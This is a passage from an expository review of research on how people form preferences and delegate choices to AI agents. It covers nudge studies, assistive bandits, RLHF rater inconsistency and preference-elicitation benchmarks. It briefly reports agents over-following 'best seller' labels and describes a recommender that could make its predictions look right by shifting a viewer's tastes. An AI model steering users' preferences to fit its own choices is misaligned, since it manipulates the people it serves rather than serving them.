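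People may also delegate too much because they expect an AI to choose as they would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make nine choices involving risk, waiting, sharing money and strategy. The participants then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o language model would choose for a human user. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's choices than to the model's. Participants also tended to predict that the model would choose as they had, and those with more experience of AI did not clearly predict better.

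He and colleagues use a simple model to show how this leads to too much delegation. Suppose an AI always picks what suits the average person, and someone's ideal choice differs from that by an amount θ. Delegating costs them θ². If they wrongly believe that the AI will go a fraction ρ of the way towards their own taste, they expect it to cost only:

(1 − ρ)²θ²

With θ = 2 and ρ = ½, they expect to lose 1 by delegating but actually lose 4. If working out the choice themselves would take effort worth 2, and guessing would be worse than either, they will delegate and end up 2 worse off than if they had worked it out.

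The model assumes that people know their own tastes. Someone who has never thought about how much risk they want in a pension may not notice that the AI's choice is wrong for them, and so may have no reason to take back control.

### An illustration with 40 undecided choices

An example with invented numbers can show why it matters which choices people delegate. Suppose a person faces 80 kinds of choice, and each comes up five times a year, for a total of 400 choices. They have already settled what they prefer in 40 of these kinds. They haven't settled the other 40, such as which coffee to buy or how to spend a free Saturday, and they need five experiences to settle each one.

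Suppose first that only their own choices count as experiences. If they delegate nothing, they settle all 40 in a year. If they delegate half of their 400 choices at random, they make each undecided choice themselves two or three times a year and take two years on average to settle it. If they delegate all the undecided choices and none of the settled ones, which is also half of the total, they never settle any of the 40. Delegating only the settled choices would not slow them down.

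The result changes if people also learn from what an AI picks. Let d be the share of the undecided choices that the person delegates, and let w be how much they learn from a delegated choice, compared with one of their own. The average number of years needed to settle a preference is then:

5 / [5(1 − d + wd)]

| How much a delegated choice counts | Delegates none | Delegates half at random | Delegates all the undecided choices |
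|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (w = 0) | 1 year | 2 years | Never |
| A fifth as much (w = 0.2) | 1 year | 1.7 years | 5 years |
| As much as their own (w = 1) | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |

If tasting the coffee is all that matters, the preference takes a year to settle, no matter who picks the coffee. If only the person's own choices count, and they delegate 55% of the undecided ones, as the newcomers did with Pat, it takes about 2.2 years. If they delegated just one in 6,150, the share of Black Friday orders that AI agents placed, each preference would settle only about an hour and a half later than it would without delegation.

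A single value of w is unlikely to fit all 40 choices. It is probably high for coffee and much lower for trade-offs such as pay against free time. If 30 of the choices are like coffee and the other ten are trade-offs on which people form preferences only by choosing, someone who delegated all 40 would have settled preferences on the 30 within a year but never on the other ten.

### What AI use does to later preferences

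No study seems to have tracked people's preferences for food, clothes or holidays over time while an AI chooses for them. The closest evidence concerns whether people prefer to talk about personal matters with an AI or with another person. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people in two experiments to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would prefer to discuss it with an AI chatbot or a human stranger. They then assigned the partner at random, so many people got the one they hadn't wanted.

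After a five-minute text conversation with either an AI or a person, people said which they would choose next time. Of the 529 who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who had talked to a person. Talking to an AI increased later interest in AI even among people who had asked for a human. Their expectations of how much emotional support AI could offer also rose to the level that people who had wanted an AI started with.

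These experiments show that an experience can change what people prefer even if they didn't choose it. In terms of the illustration, w is above zero for this preference. The experiments can't show whether choosing the partner would have added anything, because the researchers did not randomly decide who got to choose. People who had asked for the AI enjoyed talking to it more, but they had also thought better of AI beforehand.

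Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned some of them to discuss personal matters and others impersonal ones, and let the rest talk about anything. Before and after the study, people said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. They could say yes to both.

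| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Using an AI every day changed people's answers about personal conversations only if they had roughly that kind of conversation with it, as one would expect if they were learning from experience. The results cover only the 981 people who stayed, out of 2,539 who enrolled, and those who dropped out may have liked the chatbot less. The researchers also recorded what people said they would do, not whom they turned to when something went wrong.

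*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) similarly concludes that contact with AI designed to seek a relationship can create a demand for AI companionship. In both studies, people came to want the AI itself. Someone who grows fond of an AI that orders their dinner might end up with clearer or vaguer tastes in food, and neither study shows which. A direct test would randomly assign some people to let an AI choose their meals for several months and others to choose for themselves, then check whether the first group ranked dishes less consistently.

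### How an AI agent's own sensitivities affect the choice

If people learn their tastes partly from what an AI picks for them, it matters how the AI picks. AI agents respond strongly to how options are presented, often more than people do. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) tested this with a game designed for people, where players choose between baskets of hidden prizes and pay points to look inside. The researchers added nudges, which are changes in presentation that steer a choice without removing any options.

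*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) compares 14 models with people. When one basket was the default, people took it about 88% of the time, while several models took it 99% to 100% of the time. When the researchers made unhelpful information cheaper to look at, people looked at it first 57% of the time, while most models did so 83% to 100% of the time. However, some models accepted only 7% to 13% of the suggestions that came late in the game, compared with 25% for people.

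The models sometimes scored as well as people because the nudge happened to point to a good basket. Someone who looked only at the scores could have thought they were choosing well. Models that reasoned for longer sometimes responded more as people did, but Cherep and colleagues estimate that running agents this way could cost 30 to 100 times as much.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic test, in which 17 models chose between two products at a time on an imitation shopping site. The researchers added messages such as "This product is a best seller!" to one of the two. Thirty people each made 50 choices between the same pairs. The messages raised people's chance of picking a product by 9.9 percentage points on average. The effect was larger for eight of the models and smaller for the other nine.

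The largest effect, 62 points for GPT-4o, occurred when both products had the same price and rating, and the researchers did not test people under those conditions. The contrast with people was clearer for customer ratings. For 14 of the 17 models, a higher rating raised the probability of picking a product by more than 30 points, compared with 5 points for people, an increase small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the product shown first.

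Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may behave differently. But any agent that relies heavily on ratings or "best seller" labels will skew which products its user tries. If the user later treats those purchases as evidence of their own taste, as a shopper might with a shampoo she remembers buying, the agent's sensitivity to ratings and labels could shape what the user likes.

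Agents may also give people a more ordinary selection than they would have picked for themselves. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared 50 choices between pages that AI agents made on behalf of each user with the user's own observed preferences. The agents' picks were more widely popular, but the difference was small (0.21 standard deviations), and smaller still (0.08) for agents with information about the user. However, these personalised agents also seemed to pick a less varied set for each person. A user with such an agent would get more of what they already liked and fewer chances to discover something else.

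Users can influence an agent by telling it what they care about, though agents may take them too literally. Expert recommendations had almost no effect when Cherep, Ma and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust experts. When told that the user valued experts highly, the agents nearly always chose the recommended product and largely ignored price and ratings. Other stated preferences also tended to have all-or-nothing effects. If a user writes "I'm on a tight budget" in January, meaning only that they would like to spend a little less, an agent could order them the cheapest dish on the menu all year.

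## What an AI system can learn from people with unsettled preferences

An agent that takes "I'm on a tight budget" too literally can correct itself by noticing what its user asks for next. This works less well if the user is still finding out what they like, because some of their requests will be mistakes. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out mathematically when a robot can help such a person.

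### A robot that never tastes the food

A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses among N options, called arms. Each option pays rewards that vary randomly around a fixed average, which the player doesn't know at the start. If μₖ is the average reward from option k, and μ* is the highest of these averages, the player's regret after t rounds is:

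R(t) = Σₖ (μ* − μₖ) Tₖ(t)

Here Tₖ(t) is the number of times the player has taken option k. Regret is the reward the player has missed, on average, by not taking the best option every time.

In the assistive version, a person and a robot play together. Each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an option, based on what the robot took in earlier rounds and how rewarding it was.
2. The robot sees the suggestion and takes either that option or a different one.
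3. The person sees what the robot took and gets the reward. The robot never observes the reward.

An AI system that orders dinner is in roughly this position if its user never rates the food. Suppose the user knows that one restaurant satisfies them half the time. A new restaurant would satisfy them 70% of the time, but they don't know that yet. Every dinner from the known restaurant adds 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 to the regret.

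A user who already knows which restaurant is better is easy to help, even if they often suggest the wrong one by mistake. The robot can simply take whichever option they have suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. With two options, the limit is:

(μ* − μ) / (√f* − √f)²

Here μ is the average reward from the worse option, and f* and f are how often the user suggests the better and the worse option. If the user suggests the new restaurant 80% of the time and the known one 20%, the limit is 0.2/0.2 = 1. On average, the user would miss out on the equivalent of at most one good dinner because of the robot's mistakes, even over a lifetime. In at least some cases, a player who has to learn the rewards by trial and error has no such limit, and their regret keeps growing with the logarithm of the number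 of rounds.

### How copying can lock in a mistake

Now suppose the user is a greedy learner, who always suggests the restaurant with the better record so far. They try the new restaurant first. If the meal is bad, which has probability 0.3, the new restaurant's record is no good meals out of one, so they suggest the known restaurant next.

The robot has now received one suggestion for each restaurant. If it breaks ties by following the latest suggestion, it orders from the known one. The user learns nothing more about the new restaurant, so they keep suggesting the known one, and its lead in the robot's count grows every evening. The robot never orders from the new restaurant again. Over 100 dinners, the user misses about 20 good ones.

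A run of bad meals could still put the user off the new restaurant after a good first one. If a greedy user without a robot stays with the restaurant as long as at least half its meals have been good, they would eventually abandon it 43% of the time (0.3/0.7). A copying robot would keep some of these users from leaving, since it would continue to order from the new restaurant while that restaurant still led the count, but it can't help anyone whose first meal there was bad.

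Chan and colleagues prove that a greedy learner and a copying robot can keep missing the best option in this way indefinitely. Slips by someone who knows what they like cancel out over time, but a learner's mistake can prevent the experience that would correct it. Like the fruit players who stuck to bread, the user would seem to have a settled preference, since 99 out of 100 of their suggestions would be for the known restaurant.

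A robot that explores can avoid the trap. It orders from every restaurant now and then, whatever the user suggests, and otherwise follows their most frequent suggestion. The exploratory orders become rarer but never stop. Chan and colleagues prove that if the user suggests the restaurant with the best record more often than any other, the pair will eventually take the best option almost every time. In the example, if the robot sends the user back to the new restaurant eight times after a disappointing first meal, there is an 81% chance that most of the nine meals there will have been good. Until then, the user has to put up with dinners they didn't ask for, some of which would be bad if there were many restaurants to explore.

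The researchers also trained robots to help simulated people choose among four options over 50 rounds. Some robots used a model of a person who was still learning, and the model matched how that person learned. Others used a model of a person who already knew the best option but sometimes chose another by mistake. The table shows how many more rewards each simulated person got with a robot's help than without it.

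| How the simulated person chose | Robot that expected learning | Robot that assumed knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Took the option with the best record, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stayed after a reward and switched after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Suggested each option as often as it seemed likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favoured options that might turn out to be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
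| Followed a nearly perfect strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The simulated person who repeated an option after a reward and switched otherwise did badly alone but gained the most from the robot's help, because the robot could work out every reward from their suggestions. How clearly people communicate can therefore matter more than how well they choose. But no real people took part, and a robot designed for the wrong kind of learner often made things worse.

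### What the robot learns under full delegation

A robot in this model can learn only what the suggestions convey. Chan and colleagues express the limit in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that could equally well go either way. If any of N options is equally likely to be the best, and the robot is to be wrong no more than a fraction f of the time, the suggestions must convey at least this many bits about which option is best:

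(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

For 16 restaurants and a 10% error rate, that is 2.6 bits.

Chan and colleagues do not discuss people who stop making suggestions, but their model implies that a robot given no suggestions or other feedback would learn nothing about the rewards, however many dinners it ordered. If it started with 16 equally promising restaurants, it would still have a one-in-16 chance of picking the best after a year.

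The user, who would taste every dinner, could have a clear favourite by March without the robot knowing, though they could fix this by telling it in one sentence. In practice, most users would give some feedback by complaining, cancelling orders or leaving food on the plate. The inference matters more for things like pensions, where users have little to report.

The model also assumes that each option has a fixed average reward for the person to discover. This assumption fits tastes in food better than trade-offs, such as how much extra to pay for lamb, which may have no fixed answer.

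Newer theory gives stronger guarantees but assumes more about the person. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes fast methods by which a person and an assistant can learn to work together. Over time, the pair's average reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best possible plan would have achieved. No fast method can guarantee a larger share unless a standard assumption in computer science is false.

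In their model, the person knows their own preference at the start of every round. That preference can change between rounds, but not because of anything that happens in the game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that learning to help has fundamental limits when preferences can depend on earlier rounds. The guarantees therefore don't cover someone who grows fond of a dish because they picked it last week.

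Serving several people is harder than serving one. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) considers people who always suggest what they like best. A robot that explores for a while and then commits to one option can serve one such person with no regret. With several people, some combinations of tastes make the regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Whether raters' answers are preferences

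Ghafouri and colleagues, who doubt that RLHF raters always have a preference to report, sort raters' judgments into four classes. They tested the scheme on PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' replies out of 100. They found 44 cases in which one person gave identical replies to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart.

| Class | What the rater is doing | Example of scores by one person | Cases |
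|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without a view, because the task requires an answer | 10, 50 and 100 for a chatbot's reply to "Hello" | 25 |
| Constructed preference | Working out a view from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Misreading the task or not paying attention | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | 4 |
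| Genuine preference | Expressing a real attitude, which may not be firm yet | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political opinion | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers leave out non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct their answers, fix tasks that confuse people, and train on genuine preferences.

All 44 cases are contradictions, so they don't show that 57% of raters' answers are non-attitudes. The classes also depend on the researchers' view of whether a reply gives anyone a reason to prefer it. The person who scored the greeting three ways might have been judging the chatbot on the rest of the conversation.

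Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of the similar pairs they rated. But the researchers matched these pairs by prompt, and only 65 of the 136 contradictory pairs they examined further had the same reply. In the others, people may have given different scores because one reply was better.

A second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), provides a cleaner test. In it, 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system would be, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri's group picked out three pairs of requests that the group judged to mean the same thing.

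| What both requests asked about | Average rating of each version | People whose two ratings were more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

One person rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0. Inconsistencies like this do not always average out over many raters, although a common defence of RLHF assumes they do. The two averages for the app were only a point apart, even though many individuals contradicted themselves, but one wording of the reactor request raised the average by 15 points. A model trained on these reactor ratings would learn that the wording itself makes a request more dangerous. Some raters may have seen a real difference, though, since only one researcher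 decided which requests were equivalent.

### How much inconsistent raters change the labels

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters affect the overall verdict on a request. They grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and gave each rater an inconsistency score for each theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the rater's scores

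Most raters averaged below 1, so their scores were more structured than chance would produce. The researchers split the raters at the median, repeatedly drew panels of five, and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50.

When Li's group drew panels only from the more consistent half of raters, the majority label flipped for 17 of the 150 requests (11%). They report that removing the inconsistent raters flips the label for 18.6% of requests, but that figure seems to add in the 11 requests (7%) whose labels flipped when they drew panels only from the less consistent half. They had also chosen mostly borderline requests, whose labels flip more easily than those of clear cases.

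The more consistent raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the data too permissive rather than just adding random noise. But their consistency measure can't be used to tell a careless rater from a discriminating one. Someone who rates five privacy requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because the requests differ in harm will look less consistent than someone who gives them all 90. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters by this measure would produce better models.

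Li and colleagues interpret the same ratings differently, treating disagreement between people as a sign of real differences in values. For example, people who had experienced more abuse online tended to rate requests as more harmful. They also found that models predicted ratings better when adapted to each person. This would be impossible if the ratings were pure noise, although some of the improvement could come from learning that one person gives high scores to everything.

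Developers could learn more by asking people to rate some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. The repeated ratings would help developers identify people who answer at random, but not those who consistently misread the question.

### How the interface moves raters' answers

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested how much the interface affects raters whose goal stays the same. They taught people a driving game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move and gains one for every coin and 50 for reaching its destination. People then compared short stretches of driving and said which they preferred.

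People can sensibly do this in more than one way. Suppose one vehicle makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, for a score of −1. Another makes three moves towards the destination and collects nothing, for −3. The first is ahead, but it is now six moves further from the destination than the second and will finish four points behind. Someone who judges by points so far should prefer the first vehicle, while someone who judges by the quality of the driving should prefer the second. A program that assumes the wrong standard can learn the wrong goal from their answers.

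The researchers tried three ways to move people towards one standard or the other:

- **Displaying a score.** In an experiment with 124 people, displaying the points so far, or a measure of how good the driving was, moved answers towards that standard (p < 0.01 for both).
- **Training.** Teaching people to use a standard had the same effect, with ten people in each group. When people then moved to a different game, the training still worked for points so far but not for quality of driving.
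- **Changing the question.** Some people saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes had a clear effect (p < 0.05), and it was small.

The experiment on wording had only nine people in each group. In a later version with an element of chance, ten people saw the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?", and their answers moved significantly towards a standard the researchers had not been aiming for. So wording can matter, but its effects are hard to predict from experiments this small.

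Everyone in these experiments knew what earned points. People can therefore have a fixed goal and still give different answers when the interface changes, as the heavy-scale defence of stable preferences would predict. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as an opportunity. In most of their experiments, the program learned to drive better when the interface encouraged people to use the standard the program assumed. But nobody can teach raters the correct score for an offensive joke. If a new question changes their answers, developers can't tell whether the question changed how raters express their values or which values they had in mind.

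### Whether existing records are enough

One reply to the delegation argument is that AI systems already have enough data. If people delegated every choice tomorrow, a system would still have years of their purchases, searches and ratings, and it may need little new data about tastes that stay the same.

Old records have limits, however. They don't cover kinds of product the person has never bought, and they go out of date when someone moves house or has a child. They can also preserve mistakes, as with the diner who had one bad meal. And once an agent does the buying, new purchases show what the agent chose, so a system that treated them as its user's choices would be learning from its own decisions.

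### Predicting choices that people have not made

A system might also predict what people want without having seen them choose. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories described people's work, families, hobbies and deaths, with details such as income and age at death varied at random. The researchers had not yet published the 29,748 human choices they analysed, so the model could not have learned them in training.

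Two people who saw the same pair of stories agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person more often, about 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their own choice only 74% of the time.

Abdel Haq and colleagues explain these figures by assuming that people follow a true preference most of the time and otherwise answer at random. If ε is the share of random answers, the correlation between a person's two answers to the same question should be (1 − ε)². It was 0.49, which makes ε about 0.3. On this assumption, an average of 80% of people truly prefer the same life in each pair, and GPT-5.4 picks that life in 86% to 92% of pairs. But people who only lean one way could produce the same correlation, as with Converse's interviews.

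The model predicted what most Americans would choose, which is different from predicting what one person wants. Giving it a person's age, gender, family situation and answers to eight questions about things like work and risk did not noticeably improve its predictions. If an agent chose for everyone on this basis, people in the minority would regularly get the life that the majority prefers.

GPT-5.4 was also less accurate about trade-offs. When it answered directly, it gave a long life about 45% more weight relative to income than people did. When it reasoned first, it gave a long life more than twice the weight people did. Reasoning made it better at predicting which life people would pick but worse at estimating how much income they would give up for extra years. Because the model learned from what people had written, its predictions may depend on people continuing to form preferences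 and write about them, especially when new kinds of choice appear.

### Telling an agent in words

People can also tell an agent what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared this with letting the agent see their choices. In the study, 267 people made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, that would choose for them. Everyone later made 13 new choices, and the researchers checked how many the agent could predict.

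| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote after seeing the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The agent did better when it learned from a person's choices than from their instructions, but only by three percentage points (p < 0.001). The instructions still provided about two-thirds of the improvement over knowing nothing. In these simple gambles, an agent that saw only two of a person's earlier choices did as well as one with the instructions, as long as neither choice included an obviously better lottery.

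AI-written instructions did nearly as well as the choices themselves, which suggests that words can convey this kind of preference but that people find it hard to express in writing. People wrote more about the highest prize and the chance of winning, while the AI wrote more about expected value. Writing instructions was hardest for people whose choices showed patterns like the Allais paradox. For people who showed none of these patterns, instructions worked about as well as choices.

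The results varied widely from person to person. The agent that used people's choices was more accurate for 46% of them, the agent that used their instructions was more accurate for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. When Ellis and Huang asked people which agent should choose for them, 56% of those for whom one agent was more accurate picked that agent, which is not clearly better than chance.

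Lotteries may also be unusually hard to write about. Someone with a nut allergy can tell an agent what it needs to know in three words, and would not want the agent to have to infer the allergy from their choices. Everyone in the experiment wrote their instructions just after making 13 choices, which they could look back at as they wrote, but someone who had delegated such decisions from the start would have no choices of their own to describe.

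## Whether AI can help people form preferences

Someone with no past choices to describe could still ask an AI system to help them work out what they want. This is the best reply to the delegation argument, because people miss a lot when they choose alone. They avoid foods they would like and buy boots without knowing which features matter. An assistant that suggested unfamiliar options and explained confusing ones might help its users form more settled preferences than they would on their own.

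Better information alone would help. In the fruit game, a player whose guesses can be off by up to 25 points has a 41% chance of passing over the fruit worth 70 points. A description that cut the largest possible error to 10 points would lower that chance to 29%, and with a largest error of 4 points the player would never miss the fruit. An assistant could also make it cheaper to try things, for instance by finding a shop that takes back worn boots, or it could order unfamiliar things without being asked, like the robot that tries every restaurant now and then.

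### Widening what people try

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, tested how varied recommendations affect people's interest in an unfamiliar kind of music. They recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who knew fairly little about electronic music. Every weekday for four weeks, participants listened to a three-minute mix. One group heard a different style of electronic music each day, while the other heard only trance.

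After each mix, people could open a playlist to explore the tracks. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group and 9 in the trance group did so. The varied group may have liked the music slightly less (p = .10), and some of its members opened the playlist even after mixes that most of the group had disliked. Porcaro and colleagues also report that diversity helped make listeners more open to the genre.

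The statistical test seems to have compared sessions rather than people, so a few keen listeners could have produced much of the gap in playlist use. The researchers also paid people to listen, whereas someone outside a study who dislikes the first three mixes can stop listening.

AI agents may not offer this much variety. In the second study in *The Basic B*** Effect*, a generic agent's choices were less distinctive than people's own by 2.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 in the test with pages. Personalising the agent preserved more of the differences between people but narrowed the range of what each person got. An agent probably won't broaden its user's tastes unless its developers design it to.

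### Questions, examples and explanations

Having many options doesn't help a buyer much if they can't tell the options apart. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) uses the example of hiking boots. A shopping agent can ask a beginner what lug depth they want, but a beginner who doesn't know that lugs are the treads on the sole can't answer.

The CoPref model of such users divides features into three kinds, according to what a person needs before they can form a preference. This distinction comes from the economics of information.

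| Kind of feature | What the person needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | Price |
| Experience | Examples to react to | How chunky the boot looks |
| Credence | An explanation | Lug depth |

The same feature can be of different kinds for different people, since a mountain guide needs no explanation of lugs. If S(t) is the set of features on which the user has a preference at turn t, and U(t) is the set that the agent's message unlocks, then:

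S(t + 1) = S(t) ∪ U(t)

Explaining how lugs grip mud adds lug depth to the features a beginner can use to choose boots, while only asking about lug depth does not. The features a user understands also determine how well they can judge the agent's recommendations. Suppose an agent recommends five pairs of boots, one of them ideal, and all five match what the user has said about price and colour. A user who knows nothing else has a one-in-five chance of picking the ideal pair. If the user has learned why lug depth matters, and only two pairs have the right depth, the chance rises to one in two.

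Saracay and colleagues tested the model with 25 people recruited by word of mouth. Participants imagined shopping for a sweater and considered ten features, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, they could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation.

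However, the researchers counted any written answer as a preference, and Converse's interviews suggest that people can give an answer without having a view. The researchers also didn't ask anyone the same question twice without help, so it isn't clear how many people would have answered the second time anyway. A stronger test would be to ask people about necklines again a month later, with different examples, and see whether they gave the same answers.

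### How AI models did with simulated shoppers

The researchers then built a test called CoShop, in which AI agents help 300 simulated users choose clothes, films and books. Each user is based on a real person's records and played by a separate language model. The agent talks to the user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one, going only by the features on which it has formed a preference. The agent and user succeed if the user picks the last item that the real person bought or rated highly.

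When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received all the user's preferences at the start, it found the target 94.3% of the time, averaged across the three kinds of product. When it had to learn them through conversation, it and the user found the target only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models passed 56% on any kind of product through conversation. The table shows how often users picked the target with three of the models.

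| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 37% | 56% | 42% |
| Films | 35% | 21% | 46% |
| Books | 11% | 6% | 20% |

GPT-5.2 averaged 57% when users could answer any question about what they wanted, but about 28% when some features needed examples or explanations. The models rarely explained anything. About a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already said, and it stopped after two turns in 37% of conversations. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini usually continued for all five turns, which may be why it did better on films and books.

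Some of these failures look easy to fix. The agents often showed users example items but described only the features the users already knew about. Substituting full descriptions raised GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate from 36% to 46%. Newer models may also do better.

The simulated users may be harder to help than real ones. The researchers used each person's past purchases to work out which features needed explaining. By this method, every simulated reader needed an explanation before they could have a preference about a book's author, whereas a real reader can name a favourite novelist without one.

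CoPref also assumes that each user has a target item from the start and prefers whatever features that item has. Forming a preference about lug depth therefore means finding out the depth of the boots one already wanted. Despite its name, the model tests the discovery of existing preferences. It can't show whether an agent creates a new taste or pushes someone towards different boots they would like just as much. It also leaves out trade-offs, such as how much extra to pay for deeper lugs, because the target already determines the answer.

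Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption in *DiscoverLLM*, but they also train models to help users discover what they want. In their example, someone wants an essay with a "unique tone" but can't describe that tone. They realise that they want something personal but restrained only after seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. In training, the models earned a reward whenever a simulated user discovered a more specific wish.

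The researchers then asked 75 people to write with one of three models. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the conversation at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original model when instructed to help people explore. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Some people found the trained model's suggestions "a bit standardised". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may start with no direction, which would give the assistant more influence over what they come to want.

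### Easy, hard and transformative choices

In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) assumes that AI is unbiased and draws the right conclusions from its data, and asks how much it could then help people choose. That depends on the kind of choice.

In an easy choice, a person could in principle rank the options unaided. AI can make this faster and more accurate by finding restaurants, estimating the risk of a shellfish allergy, or asking questions that help people see how much they value something. It can be rational to watch the first good film a system suggests, even if a better one exists, because searching takes time. But a system can also improve its predictions by changing the viewer's tastes. If it keeps suggesting thrillers, the viewer may grow to like them through exposure, which will make the predictions look right.

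Chang argues that the options in a hard choice are on a par. AI can't identify the better option because there isn't one, but Villiger thinks it can help people commit. Someone torn between becoming a doctor and becoming a philosopher might talk it over with a chatbot and think of a new reason for one of them, or adopt one from the chatbot's text.

Hard choices also create a problem for systems that learn from behaviour. Someone who commits to tennis when it is on a par with football will keep choosing tennis, just like someone who preferred it all along. A system that can't tell the two apart may treat an open choice as settled, and so never point out that the person could commit to something else.

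Villiger thinks AI can't make transformative choices rational. Some researchers have proposed software that would use a patient's emails and social media posts to predict what they want. Similar software could try to use the baby videos someone watches to predict whether they would value being a parent. But it would need a rule linking baby videos to happy parenthood, and that rule would have to come from other people's lives, because the person has never been a parent.

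Even good data on other parents would be hard to apply. If parents value parenthood at 80 on some scale, the number means little to someone who doesn't know how their own scale compares, just as 80 degrees means little unless we know whether it is Celsius or Fahrenheit. Aligning two temperature scales requires two shared points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and Villiger doubts that people's values have any. A prediction also wouldn't settle whether someone should go by their present values or those they would have as a parent, a problem that Paul raises too.

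A forecast based on other people's lives might still be useful. Someone who learned that most people like them regretted moving abroad could reasonably hesitate to move.

### Norms for a good assistant

A system can't aim to satisfy a preference that its user doesn't have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that it instead follow norms suited to its role. On their account, a good assistant admits it is unsure what the user wants, and doesn't assume a preference in one setting carries over to another. It respects the user's deeper values as well as their latest request, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It may refuse to help the user harm someone else. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without claiming to know which is better.

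Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works partly by teaching a system a standard for assistants. Raters usually judge which answer is more helpful or less harmful, which is evidence about that standard rather than about what the raters want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system can simply learn its user's preferences for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost.

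The main objection is that somebody has to set the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by each kind of system to negotiate them. The norms could, for example, give copyright holders a veto over an AI that writes copyrighted stories, even if most users would enjoy it. Where people haven't reached an agreement, a system could follow the norms they would have agreed to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect this to be easier than ranking everyone's preferences on a single scale.

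Hypothetical agreements give a lot of power to whoever decides what people would have agreed to. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that real agreements don't guarantee good norms either, even when the process is legitimate, because majorities have often endorsed discriminatory ones. People's judgments about norms can also be as unsettled as their tastes. For instance, the average harm rating of a request about a nuclear reactor depended on how the request was worded.

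Norms for assistants also don't settle many particular choices. An adviser can stay neutral when someone is deciding between law and teaching, but an agent that has to order dinner by seven must choose either the lamb or the lentils.

### Limits on how AI changes preferences

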